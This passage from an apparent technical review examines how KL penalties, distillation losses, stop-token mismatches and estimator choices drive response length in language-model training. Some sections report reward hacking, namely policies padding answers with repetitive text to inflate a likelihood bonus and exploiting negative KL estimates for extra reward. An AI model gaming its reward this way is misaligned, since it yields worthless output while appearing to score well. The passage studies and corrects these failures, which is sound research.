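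Later methods often drop the future terms. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust Region Policy Distillation* that the sum has "an inherent length bias" and high variance, so a common approach is to use only the current token's log ratio. Their own method adds back an average of the later terms, and they report that it discourages both very short and very long responses. Zhang (2026) notes in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that the current token's log ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for a fixed piece of text, but a biased one for the divergence between whole responses.

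Computing the divergence exactly at each token does not restore the missing terms. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, compare the models over the entire vocabulary, but they treat the student's text as fixed during each update. They point out that the resulting gradient is generally not the gradient of the whole-response divergence. They also divide by the length of the response, so a large mismatch at one token counts for less in a longer response.

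Dropping the future terms removes a pressure towards short responses. Several distillation studies from 2026 instead report that student models write far too much.

### Two stop tokens for the same decision

Yang, Yu and colleagues trace much of this excess length to a disagreement over how to stop. Their main student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had only been pretrained. Its teacher, Qwen3-4B, had also been through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. They trained the student with local updates on mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 64 responses per step and a cap of 7,168 tokens per response.

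Responses grew longer during training until many reached the token limit, often long after the student had found the answer. In one test with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the student solved a problem about two cyclists within 462 tokens and filled the remaining 7,730 with redundant text. In another, it repeated a block headed "Final Answer" 704 times.

Qwen3's base models end a text with an end-of-document token, while the post-trained models usually use an end-of-turn token. At the ends of its responses, the student initially gave its own stop token a probability of about 0.8 and the teacher's about 10⁻¹¹. Whenever the student stopped, it used a token to which the teacher gave a low probability, so the updates pushed that token's probability down to near zero. The student almost never sampled the teacher's stop token, so it had almost no chance to learn it.

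Continuing can bring the student closer to the teacher even when the teacher would probably have stopped. Suppose the teacher gives 0.9 to its own stop token, 0.001 to the student's, and 0.099 to continuing. If the student can't use the teacher's stop token, always stopping has a divergence of 6.9 nats, and always continuing has a divergence of 2.3. Continuing past three such points would add up to about 6.9 nats, the same as stopping at the first, but the local update doesn't include future mismatch.

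Yang, Yu and colleagues tested four fixes on this pair of models:

| Fix | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared stopping rule | Either token ends a response during sampling | Length grew almost exactly as before |
| 2. Teacher mapping | All of the teacher's stopping probability moves to the student's own token | Length stayed much closer to the teacher's |
| 3. Combined stop action | Training compares the two models' total stopping probabilities | Similar to fix 2 |
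| 4. Single stop token | As in fix 2, and the student loses access to its other stop tokens | Similar to fix 2 |

The first fix failed because the student almost never sampled the token that the fix made available. The other three changed the comparison between the models and kept the student's stopping probability from collapsing. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the fixes that changed how the training signal treated stopping worked.

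The same failure appeared in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, two other families of open models. Gemma's base and instruction-tuned versions have the same two stop tokens in their configuration files, but the base version mostly uses one and the instruction-tuned version the other. Developers therefore cannot rule out a mismatch by comparing settings and need to look at the stop tokens' probabilities. Combining the stop tokens helped in both families, but the students' stopping probabilities took longer to recover than in Qwen3. Llama's responses remained much longer than the teacher's.

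K2-Horizon-7B provided a control because its developers had released checkpoints from several stages of training. Students that started from the later checkpoints already gave substantial probability to the teacher's preferred stop token. Their response lengths were stable, and combining the stop tokens made little difference.

A student that started from the pretrained K2-Horizon checkpoint behaved less predictably. It initially preferred a different stop token from the teacher's, but sampled the teacher's often enough to learn it. Later in a 400-step run, the probabilities of both tokens fell towards zero and almost every response reached the length cap. Combining the tokens slowed this collapse but did not prevent it. Yang, Yu and colleagues do not determine the cause.

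The missing future terms may explain a smaller effect. Even with combined stop tokens, responses in the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma runs got longer at first and then shorter. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the local update contributed to this, since the future terms it omits are largest while the student is still far from the teacher. None of the four fixes restores those terms, so the experiments do not test this suggestion. Yang, Yu and colleagues also mention the local update as a possible cause of the late collapse in K2-Horizon, although the omitted terms should have shrunk by then if the student had moved closer to the teacher.

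In the runs with mismatched stop tokens, rewarding only closeness to the teacher made responses longer. A KL penalty could also lengthen responses if the reference used a different stop token from the policy. The usual set-up avoids this at the start, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. Developers who take the reference from another stage of training would need to check that the stop tokens match.

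Combining the tokens is also safe only if they have the same function. In these experiments, each ended the response to a single question. But an agent might use one token to finish its turn and another to hand over to a tool, so combining them could disrupt the task.

### Other explanations for long responses in distillation

The direction of the KL divergence also affects length. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base students with both KL(student || teacher), the direction that a KL penalty uses, and opposite-direction KL. In the runs described here, the students wrote the training responses, which the code cut off at 4,096 tokens. The researchers then measured the students' average response length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

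| Teacher | KL(student \|\| teacher) | Opposite-direction KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8,166 tokens | 582 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,186 tokens | 3,095 tokens |

Accuracy was between 69% and 70% in all four cases. On harder problems, responses from the students trained with KL(student || teacher) also averaged close to the length limit. Training with KL(teacher || student) mostly gave shorter responses there too, although with the larger teacher the responses averaged 8,152 tokens on one set of competition problems.

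Zhao and colleagues link the long responses to a loss of randomness. KL(student || teacher) concentrates the student's probability on a few continuations, and in the long training runs the entropy of its next-token distribution fell close to zero. With the smaller teacher, raising the training cutoff gradually, and only while entropy stayed above a threshold, reduced the average response length across four test sets from 8,185 to 2,688 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 40.0%.

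Mismatched stop tokens may have contributed, because this study also paired a base student with post-trained Qwen3 teachers. Two formulas in the paper by Piskorz and colleagues suggest why the direction of the KL would then matter. Under KL(teacher || student), the push on a token's logit equals the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. If the teacher gives a stop token 0.9 and the student gives it 10⁻¹¹, the push is about 0.9, so the student can learn the token quickly. Under KL(student || teacher), the push is proportional to the student's probability, so it is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Comparing the models over the whole vocabulary, as Zhao and colleagues did, does not remove this dependence on the student's probability.

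Their shorter training runs are compatible with both explanations. With a cutoff of 128 tokens and the smaller teacher, training with KL(student || teacher) led to answers averaging 521 tokens on GSM8K, and entropy remained stable. But few answers would have ended within 128 tokens, so training would have had little opportunity to suppress the student's stop token. An experiment that combined the stop tokens and then varied the direction of the divergence could distinguish between the explanations.

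### Padding with predictable text

Some rewards that use a reference model encourage length outright. In Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, the task was to answer requests while meeting constraints that a program could check, such as using certain keywords. With the checker as the only source of reward, Qwen3-1.7B met more constraints but gave worse answers, and its average response shrank from 485 to 152 tokens. The researchers then tried adding a bonus for text that was likely under the reference:

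$$\text{bonus} = 0.1 \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

Here s_t is the request without its constraints, plus the response so far. A response could earn the bonus only if it met at least one of the constraints. Average length rose to 1,677 tokens. The quality score, assigned by another language model on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 before training to 1.91. The share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 71% to 18%, a sign of heavy repetition.

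Repetition increases the bonus because the bonus depends on the average log-probability per token. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −1.5 under the reference, which gives a bonus of 0.022. Adding 300 highly predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.05, raises the average to −0.41 and triples the bonus to 0.066. The added text increases the bonus even if it is worthless, as long as it is easier to predict than the text before it.

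A summed KL penalty would not reward this padding. If both models give every repeated token a probability of 95%, the 300 tokens leave the penalty unchanged. They also cannot dilute a large log ratio earlier in the response, because the penalty adds the log ratios instead of averaging them.

The KL penalty also does little to prevent repetition. It penalizes the policy for starting to repeat itself where the reference would have stopped, but once a phrase has appeared many times, the reference may also assign a high probability to repeating it again. Gu and colleagues observed a related problem in distillation, where students, especially small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that received high scores from the teacher. They countered it by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's during sampling, with a weight of 20%.

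Yoon and colleagues solved their problem by limiting how much reward a response could get for its likelihood. The reference model answered each request once with the constraints and once without, and the average log-probabilities of these two answers set a range. Responses within the range received a fixed bonus if they met at least one constraint, and responses above it received no reward. Average length was then 550 tokens, and quality stayed at its original level. Without the upper limit, average length rose to 780 tokens and quality fell to 3.51.

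### When the measured penalty becomes negative

The true KL divergence cannot be negative, but a training program's estimate of it can be if the program samples from different probabilities than those it uses in the log ratios. Subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward, so the policy can gain reward by making the estimate as low as possible. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for a widely used training library, warns that this may be easier for a model to learn than the intended task.

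One cause is a minimum response length. Until the response reaches the minimum, the software ignores the stop token and chooses among the others. If the program still computes log ratios from the original probabilities, and the models agree apart from the stop token, each forced token has a log ratio of

$$\log\frac{1-p}{1-h}$$

where p and h are again the stopping probabilities of the policy and the reference. A policy that puts 99% of its probability on a stop token that the software ignores, where the reference puts 1%, has a log ratio of −4.6 at every forced token. With a minimum of 50 tokens and a β of 0.02, this adds 4.6 to the reward, which could easily exceed anything the task offers. The FAQ describes the model as giving the stop token a very low probability, but the formula is negative only when the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference does.

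This exploit ends when the response reaches the minimum length. With other sampling settings, every additional token can increase the reward. Nucleus sampling, for example, discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest. Suppose the policy puts 10% of its probability on tokens that the software always discards, and divides the other 90% in the same proportions as the reference. Every sampled token then has a log ratio of log 0.9, or about −0.105. Over 1,000 tokens the total is −105 nats, which adds 2.1 to the reward at a β of 0.02, and a response twice as long gets twice the increase.

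Hugging Face recommends turning off the minimum length and sampling from the full distribution. Another option is to compute the log ratios from the altered probabilities that the software uses. Yang, Yu and colleagues did this for the student in their fourth fix, where removing stop tokens would otherwise have created the same kind of discrepancy.

A negative total for one response is normal, but an average over many responses that stays well below zero points to a fault, and the training library prints a warning when this happens. A user quoted one such warning, with a measured KL of about −5,530, in *Unstable PPO training*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. The warning included advice to check the generation settings, but the user had already tried several changes, including setting a minimum length, and had not found the cause.

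## Reading the code: what each implementation charges

The results for the exact objective apply to a training run only if the code follows that objective's gradient, and much current code does not. How a run penalizes extra steps depends on the formula that estimates the divergence, whether the code puts the estimate in the reward or the loss, and what the code divides it by. In a common set-up for verifiable rewards, the penalty on a token does not depend on the tokens after it, so the penalty for continuing a response is the same whether 10 or 10,000 tokens follow.

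### Three ways to estimate the divergence

A response contains one sampled token at each position, so the code usually estimates the divergence there from a single log ratio. Most code uses one of three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post. Let u be the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

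The first, k1, is the log ratio, which averages to the KL divergence but varies widely from token to token. k2 is never negative, but its average is close to the KL only when the two models are similar. k3 adds u − 1 to k1, which keeps every value at or above zero. The average stays the same because u averages 1 over the policy's own samples.

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the estimates are 0.69, 0.24 and 0.19. With the probabilities swapped, they are −0.69, 0.24 and 0.31.

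*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports a small simulation in which k3 had smaller errors than k1. But k3 can have larger errors when the models are very different. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by sampling from a bell curve much narrower than the reference curve. Over four runs, the standard deviation of k1 stayed near 0.7, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

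The same example applies to all the implementations below. Two responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, every sampled token has a log ratio of 0.01, and β is 0.04. Summing k1 over the tokens gives 1 nat for the shorter response and 10 nats for the longer one, which lowers their rewards by 0.04 and 0.4. k3 is about 0.00005 per token, so summing it lowers the rewards by about 0.0002 and 0.002. The two estimators agree on average over many samples, because rarer tokens with negative log ratios lower the average of k1 and raise that of k3.

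### Penalty in the reward and penalty in the loss

Training does not use the size of the estimate directly. It uses the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and a good estimate of the divergence can give a bad estimate of its gradient. If K is an estimate for a whole response y, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[K(y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[K(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla K(y)\big]$$

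The first part arises because changing the policy changes which responses it generates, and the second because the same change also alters the estimate for a given response.

When the penalty is in the reward, the code treats K as a fixed number, like any other reward, and so computes the first part. When the penalty is in the loss, the quantity that training software minimises, the code differentiates K directly. This gives only the second part, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the random sampling of tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that either part alone generally gives the wrong gradient, and that putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the correct one when the samples come from the current policy.

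Every implementation multiplies the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability by a weight. A positive weight makes the token less likely, so comparing the weights shows what each implementation penalises.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, typically has k1 in the reward. For k1 the second part of the gradient averages zero, so the first part is the whole gradient. The weight on token t is

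$$\beta \sum_{s=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid s_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid s_s)}$$

where s_s is the text before token s. The sum starts at the current token because a choice cannot affect the log ratios before it. In the example, the first token has a weight of 0.04 in the short response and 0.4 in the long one, and the last token has a weight of 0.0004 in both. This is the gradient of the exact objective as long as the code does not discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, the first token's weight in the long response would fall from 0.4 to about 0.25.

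With k1 in the loss, differentiating the log ratio removes the reference model's term. Every token's gradient then has the same weight, β (here 0.04), regardless of the probability the reference model assigns to that token. Over the policy's own samples, these gradients cancel on average because the policy's probabilities must always add up to 1. The code can therefore display a correct KL value while the penalty only adds noise.

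With k2 in the loss, the weight is β times the token's own log ratio, or 0.0004 for every token in both responses. This weight gives the correct gradient of the divergence at that position, given the text so far.

Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. It applies to code only if the code adds up the log ratios before squaring them, which gives weights of 0.04 and 0.4. Squaring each token's log ratio before adding gives different weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to common faults in reinforcement learning code, repeats the equivalence when it advises developers to put k1 in the reward. The advice is sound for the exact objective, but k2 in token-by-token code is not a substitute for k1 in the reward.

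Many recipes with verifiable rewards use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has k3 in the loss. Each token's weight is β(1 − u), which is also about 0.0004 for every token in the example. On average, the update at each position follows the gradient of the opposite-direction KL, KL(reference || policy). The policy still generates the text that precedes each position, so, as Tang and Munos note, the update is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

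A few experiments have also put k3 in the reward. Since k3 is never negative, this penalises tokens the policy already underuses as well as those it overuses. Putting k3 in the reward leaves out the second part of the gradient, which would have corrected this.

### Later tokens and the decision to continue

Token-by-token k2 and k3 in the loss leave out future mismatch, as the local updates in distillation do, so they also lack the push towards stopping in Proposition 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing term for k3. If the objective penalises the sum of k3 over a response, the correct weight on a token is β times the sum of its own log ratio and the k3 values of all later tokens. The loss version omits those later values even when every sample comes from the current policy.

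Suppose again that a policy continues on to check its answer where the reference would stop with probability 0.99, and that the rest of the check adds 5 nats of mismatch with the reference. With k1 in the reward, the first token of the check has a weight of 9.6β, from 4.6 nats for continuing and 5 for the rest of the check. With k2 in the loss, the weight is 4.6β, and with k3 in the loss, it is 0.99β. If the check were ten times as long, with 50 nats of mismatch, the k1 weight would rise to 54.6β and the other two would not change.

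The loss versions therefore still discourage the policy from continuing past a likely ending. The mismatch inside the check only pulls the check's own tokens towards the reference.

The figure of 0.99β is close to the maximum for k3. A token's weight in the loss cannot exceed β, however unlikely the token is under the reference. Negative weights have no limit. If the policy stops with probability 0.001 and the reference with probability 0.99, the stop token has a weight of about −989β under k3, compared with −6.9β under k2, on the rare occasions when the policy samples it.

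As with opposite-direction KL in distillation, k3 is on average much better than k2 at restoring a lost stop token. The expected push on the token's logit is 0.989β with k3 and 0.011β with k2. But almost all of k3's push comes from one sample in a thousand, so a run may go a long time without it and then get it in one very large update.

Changing the direction also changes the best policy. Tang and Munos give the optimum for opposite-direction KL:

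$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier fork, where the reference gives long, correct answers 10% of the time, a β of 0.5 now produces 59% long answers instead of 45%. At a β of 0.1, the share is 91% instead of over 99.9%. So the same β can produce more long answers than before or fewer, but the number of tokens in a long answer still makes no difference.

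### Dividing by length

Code rarely uses the plain sum of the per-token terms. GRPO's usual formula, found, for example, in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), divides the sum for each response by the number of tokens in that response. *KDRL* (2025), a method that combines distillation with reinforcement learning, divides by the number of tokens in all the responses to a prompt. Shah and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the batch. Another option is to divide by a constant, such as the length cap.

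Applied to k1 in the example, these choices give the following totals:

| Divisor | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| The response's own length | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| All 1,100 tokens in the two responses | 0.000036 | 0.00036 |
| A constant of 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |

A penalty in the loss gives the policy no reason to write shorter responses, even with the divisors that, unlike a per-response mean, appear to charge for length. A longer response may have a larger total penalty, but the software treats the length of each sampled response as fixed. The divisor only decides how strongly each token's update counts. Under a per-response mean, a token in the 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in the 100-token response.

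GRPO divides the reward term by the same number, so the balance between reward and penalty at each token doesn't change. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that dividing the reward term can itself change response lengths.

The divisor matters more when the penalty is in the reward. Suppose a response departs from the reference by 1 nat at one token and matches it everywhere else. If the code subtracts the mean log ratio times a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty is 0.0004 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.00004 for one of 1,000. Adding text that the reference would also have written therefore lowers the penalty, which creates an incentive to pad.

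Developers often leave the divisor at its default. *What Broke & Why* reports that the same recipe gives different results in the training libraries TRL, veRL and Open-R1 because their defaults for averaging differ. It recommends recording the averaging mode, the estimator and where it is placed with every result.

### When GRPO rescales the penalty

Moving the penalty into the reward does not by itself recover the exact objective under GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response then receives the same score. If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before this normalization, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the penalty too.

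If two correct answers of 100 tokens and two of 1,000 have the penalties from the example, 0.04 and 0.4, their rewards are 0.96 and 0.6. After normalisation, the short answers score +1 and the long ones −1. The scores would be almost the same if β were a thousand times smaller, because the penalties would still be the only difference between the rewards. On prompts that the model always solves, even a very small coefficient can therefore push the model strongly towards responses with a smaller total log ratio, which will often be the shorter ones. On prompts with a mix of right and wrong answers, the reward for correctness dominates and the same coefficient has little effect.

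Yao and colleagues describe the problem more generally. For rewards of 0 or 1, they show that GRPO with its normalisation maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate, instead of p. The normalisation rescales the reward by an amount that depends on the prompt, and the penalty should not be rescaled with it. They report that training with the penalty in the reward collapsed. They instead normalise only the task reward and then subtract, at each token, β times the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards. With their main large model, this increased the share of mathematics problems solved within 16 attempts, and the policy drifted less than with the usual methods that put the penalty in the loss.

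### The corrected estimator in DeepSeek-V3.2

So far the samples have come from the current policy, but developers often generate a large batch of responses and make several updates from it, so every update after the first uses text from a slightly older policy. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's term by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one, within limits. Liu and colleagues note that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits this correction.

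*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds it to k3:

$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\,\big(u_t - 1 - \log u_t\big)$$

The extra ratio also corrects the gradient, restoring the intended direction of the KL at each position. When the software differentiates the product, the ratio contributes u − 1 − log u and k3 contributes 1 − u. These add up to −log u, the token's own log ratio, which is multiplied by the probability ratio. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves the same result for samples from the current policy.

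DeepSeek made the change mainly for stability. If the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, ordinary k3 has a weight of −499β. The corrected version has a weight of about −6.2β when the old and current policies agree. According to the report, the huge weights in the original made updates noisy and gradually made the model's samples worse.

The correction compares the models one token at a time, so it does not add the missing terms for later tokens. DeepSeek also still divides by response length. Its reward for reasoning and agent tasks includes a separate length penalty.

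### The implementations compared

The weights below are for the first token of the example's two responses, before any division of the loss:

| Implementation | What a token's penalty depends on | Weight at 100 and 1,000 tokens | Do extra tokens make continuing cost more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, summed | Its own log ratio and all later ones | 0.04 and 0.4 | Yes, if they depart from the reference |
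| k1 in the reward, averaged over the response | The mean log ratio | 0.0004 and 0.0004 | No, and matching tokens reduce the cost |
| k1 in the reward, then GRPO normalisation | The response's total compared with the rest of its group | Varies with the group | Yes, if they depart from the reference, by an amount β does not fix |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing, on average | 0.04 and 0.04, which cancel over many samples | No |
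| k2 in the loss, whole response | The total log ratio | 0.04 and 0.4 | Yes, if they depart from the reference |
| k2 in the loss, token by token | Its own log ratio | 0.0004 and 0.0004 | No |
| k3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Its own ratio, in the opposite direction | 0.0004 and 0.0004 | No |
| Corrected k3 in the loss | Its own log ratio | 0.0004 and 0.0004 | No |

None of these is a fixed penalty per token. If every log ratio in the example were zero, the weights for k1 in the loss would be nonzero but cancel, those in GRPO's normalised version would depend only on the task reward, and all the others would be zero.

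### Experiments on whether the choice matters

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answer. At a β of 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave almost the same reward for a given divergence from the reference as using the correct token-level gradient. Tang and Munos suggest that this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal, and that the choice of method might matter in longer runs.

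They then distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one, with no task reward. Here the models began far apart, and k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full gradient, which includes terms for later tokens, reduced it faster. The divergence was summed over tokens, so shorter responses could have caused part of the faster drop.

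Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1 and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. They did not divide rewards by a group's standard deviation, so their version of k1 in the reward avoids GRPO's rescaling. At a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward led to higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. The average relative gain for Qwen was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology; for Llama, it was 15.94% and 3.65%, respectively.

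k3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and k1 in the loss made several runs unstable. In a shorter test with Qwen, putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient, also beat k3 in the loss. This supports their view that the gradient is what matters, and not the estimator as such.

The comparison is less clear about the strength of the penalty, because it fixes β and lets the divergence vary. Lower values of β gave better accuracy with both methods. The policy trained with k1 in the reward also ended up further from the reference when KL was measured in the opposite direction, so a weaker constraint may explain part of its advantage. But Shah and colleagues examined this KL and the policy's entropy and concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

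Liu and colleagues compared only loss versions, using GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems. The setup they describe for the smaller of their two models has a β of 0.5, which is 500 times the value in Tang and Munos's comparison. Average scores on their mathematics tests were:

| Model | Before training | No penalty | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
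| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.0 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 29.6 | 31.4 |

The scores for k1 in the loss are close to those with no penalty, as the derivation predicts. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 and made training steadier, but it scored slightly lower. At this strength, accuracy depended far more on whether there was a working penalty than on whether that penalty was k2 or k3.

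In the 7B run, k3 also produced shorter and more variable responses than k2, even though it restrained the policy less. So a weaker penalty does not always lead to longer text, although one pair of runs is limited evidence.

Applying an estimator to a whole response can matter much more. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* for diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text together instead of writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training was steady with k2 in the loss, collapsed with k1 and made little progress with k3. For a whole response, k3 includes the exponential of the summed log ratio, so it can grow exponentially with length. If every log ratio in the example were −0.01, u would be 2.7 for the short response and about 22,000 for the long one.

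The three main studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Tang and Munos's reward experiment and Liu and colleagues' runs compared one version of the loss with another, and neither version was designed to penalise the choice to continue using the KL terms from later tokens. Shah and colleagues included those later terms, but switching from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward also reverses the direction of the KL. A cleaner test of the effect on length would compare token-by-token k2 in the loss with k1 in the reward, which differ only in the later terms, and would record when the responses end.

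## Testing the charge in preference training by changing the coefficient

If the KL penalty restrains length, raising its coefficient should shorten responses. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct early test of this in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B with PPO and subtracted the penalty from the reward, so the penalty for later departures from the reference model could count against earlier tokens.

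### Tripling the coefficient

The researchers used three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies. They raised β from its usual 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values kept training from converging.

| Dataset | Before reinforcement learning | β = 0.04 | β = 0.12 |
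|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens, reward −0.45 | 230 tokens, reward 0.25 | 120 tokens, reward −0.06 |
| Stack | 203 tokens, reward 0.05 | 257 tokens, reward 0.74 | 250 tokens, reward 0.30 |
| RLCD | 59 tokens, reward 4.4 | 94 tokens, reward 5.5 | 97 tokens, reward 5.2 |

Tripling β removed 85% of the added length on WebGPT, 13% on Stack and none on RLCD.

We can learn little about the penalty from the Stack result, because the software cut off test responses at 256 tokens and most of them must have reached that limit. Cutoffs also make the WebGPT result harder to interpret. During training, responses to those questions could be at most 156 tokens long, so the test average of 230 is longer than anything the policy had written in training. The policy had apparently learned not to stop within 156 tokens, and it kept writing past that point in testing.

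The reward also fell on all three datasets, so the shorter WebGPT answers may just mean that the policy learned less. At the usual β, almost all of the gain in reward on WebGPT came with longer responses. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Reward models often score longer text higher regardless of its quality. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to remove this bias from the reward model itself in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*.

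In a separate run on RLCD, Singhal and colleagues penalized length directly, subtracting one fiftieth of the reward's standard deviation from the reward for each token. Average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, and the reward was 5.2. Tripling β gave the same reward but an average length of 97 tokens. On this dataset, then, a stronger KL penalty limited the reward without shortening responses as the length penalty did.

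### Rewarding length itself

In a companion test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{T}{L} - 1\right|$$

T is the number of tokens in the response and L is a target. They trained with the penalty and without it, and also sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives average lengths in tokens:

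| Dataset | Before training | Target | With penalty | Without penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 156 | 118 | 167 | 141 |
| Stack | 203 | 250 | 252 | 248 | 249 |
| RLCD | 59 | 120 | 98 | 163 | 117 |

The penalty kept length closer to its starting value on WebGPT and RLCD. It made almost no difference on Stack, where the target was just under the cutoff.

The target length, L, makes the other two results harder to interpret. This reward falls once a response exceeds L, so a well-trained policy should not exceed it. Without the penalty, the RLCD policy produced 163 tokens, overshooting L by 43. With the penalty, it produced 98, falling short by 22. The gap between the two lengths therefore includes a training error as well as any charge for length.

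The longest-of-eight column helps estimate how large the exact charge should have been. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing the longest of eight responses gives a KL divergence from the reference of at most log 8 − 7/8, or 1.2 nats. At a β of 0.04, that is a penalty of at most about 0.05 units of reward. Raising the WebGPT average from 118 tokens to 141 would have increased the reward by roughly 0.15 if most responses stayed below the target, so the exact objective would probably have favoured longer responses than the penalised run produced. Training lasted only 150 to 200 steps, so the policy may not have reached the optimum, or it may have departed from the reference in other ways that increased the penalty for continuing a response.

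The penalty improved the text. A panel of language-model judges chose the penalised RLCD policy's answers over the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the much longer answers written without the penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler.

### Why these runs cannot separate tokens from departures

The WebGPT result is hard to reconcile with the view that the penalty has no practical effect. It is consistent with a charge on departures from the reference, which should pull average length back towards the reference's as β rises but not below it, whereas a charge on every token should eventually push it below. At a β of 0.12, all three policies still wrote more than the starting model.

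That does not rule out a charge on every token, because a reward that favours length can hide it. Suppose the reference stops with a probability of 1% at each token, for an average of 100 tokens, and the reward rises by 0.00024 per token. The best policy's average length would then be:

| β | KL penalty alone | KL penalty plus 0.001β per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 247 tokens | 199 tokens |
| 0.12 | 125 tokens | 111 tokens |
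| 0.5 | 105 tokens | 95 tokens |

Both columns fall steeply as β rises from 0.04 to 0.12, but stay above 100. They can be told apart only in the last row, and Singhal and colleagues could not train with a β that high.

A reward that is neutral about length would make a better test. Singhal and colleagues came close to one on Stack, where they removed preference pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting reward correlated with length at only −0.09. Training on it produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO.

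A charge on every token could explain this drop, but so could the reward, if the best answers to technical questions tend to be short. Raising β with this balanced reward would help show which explanation is right, though Singhal and colleagues report no such run. Answers should lengthen again towards 203 tokens if the penalty falls on departures, and become shorter still if a charge on every token dominates.

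*MT-R1-Zero* also compared runs with and without the penalty under a learned reward, scoring translations with a network trained on human judgements. Without the penalty, quality improved substantially before responses began to lengthen, so the policy could earn its reward without the extra text. The penalised runs used k3 in the loss with a β of 0.01, so any restraint on length must have come from the penalty's effect on the probabilities of individual tokens, including the stop token.

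### The summed log ratio as a reward

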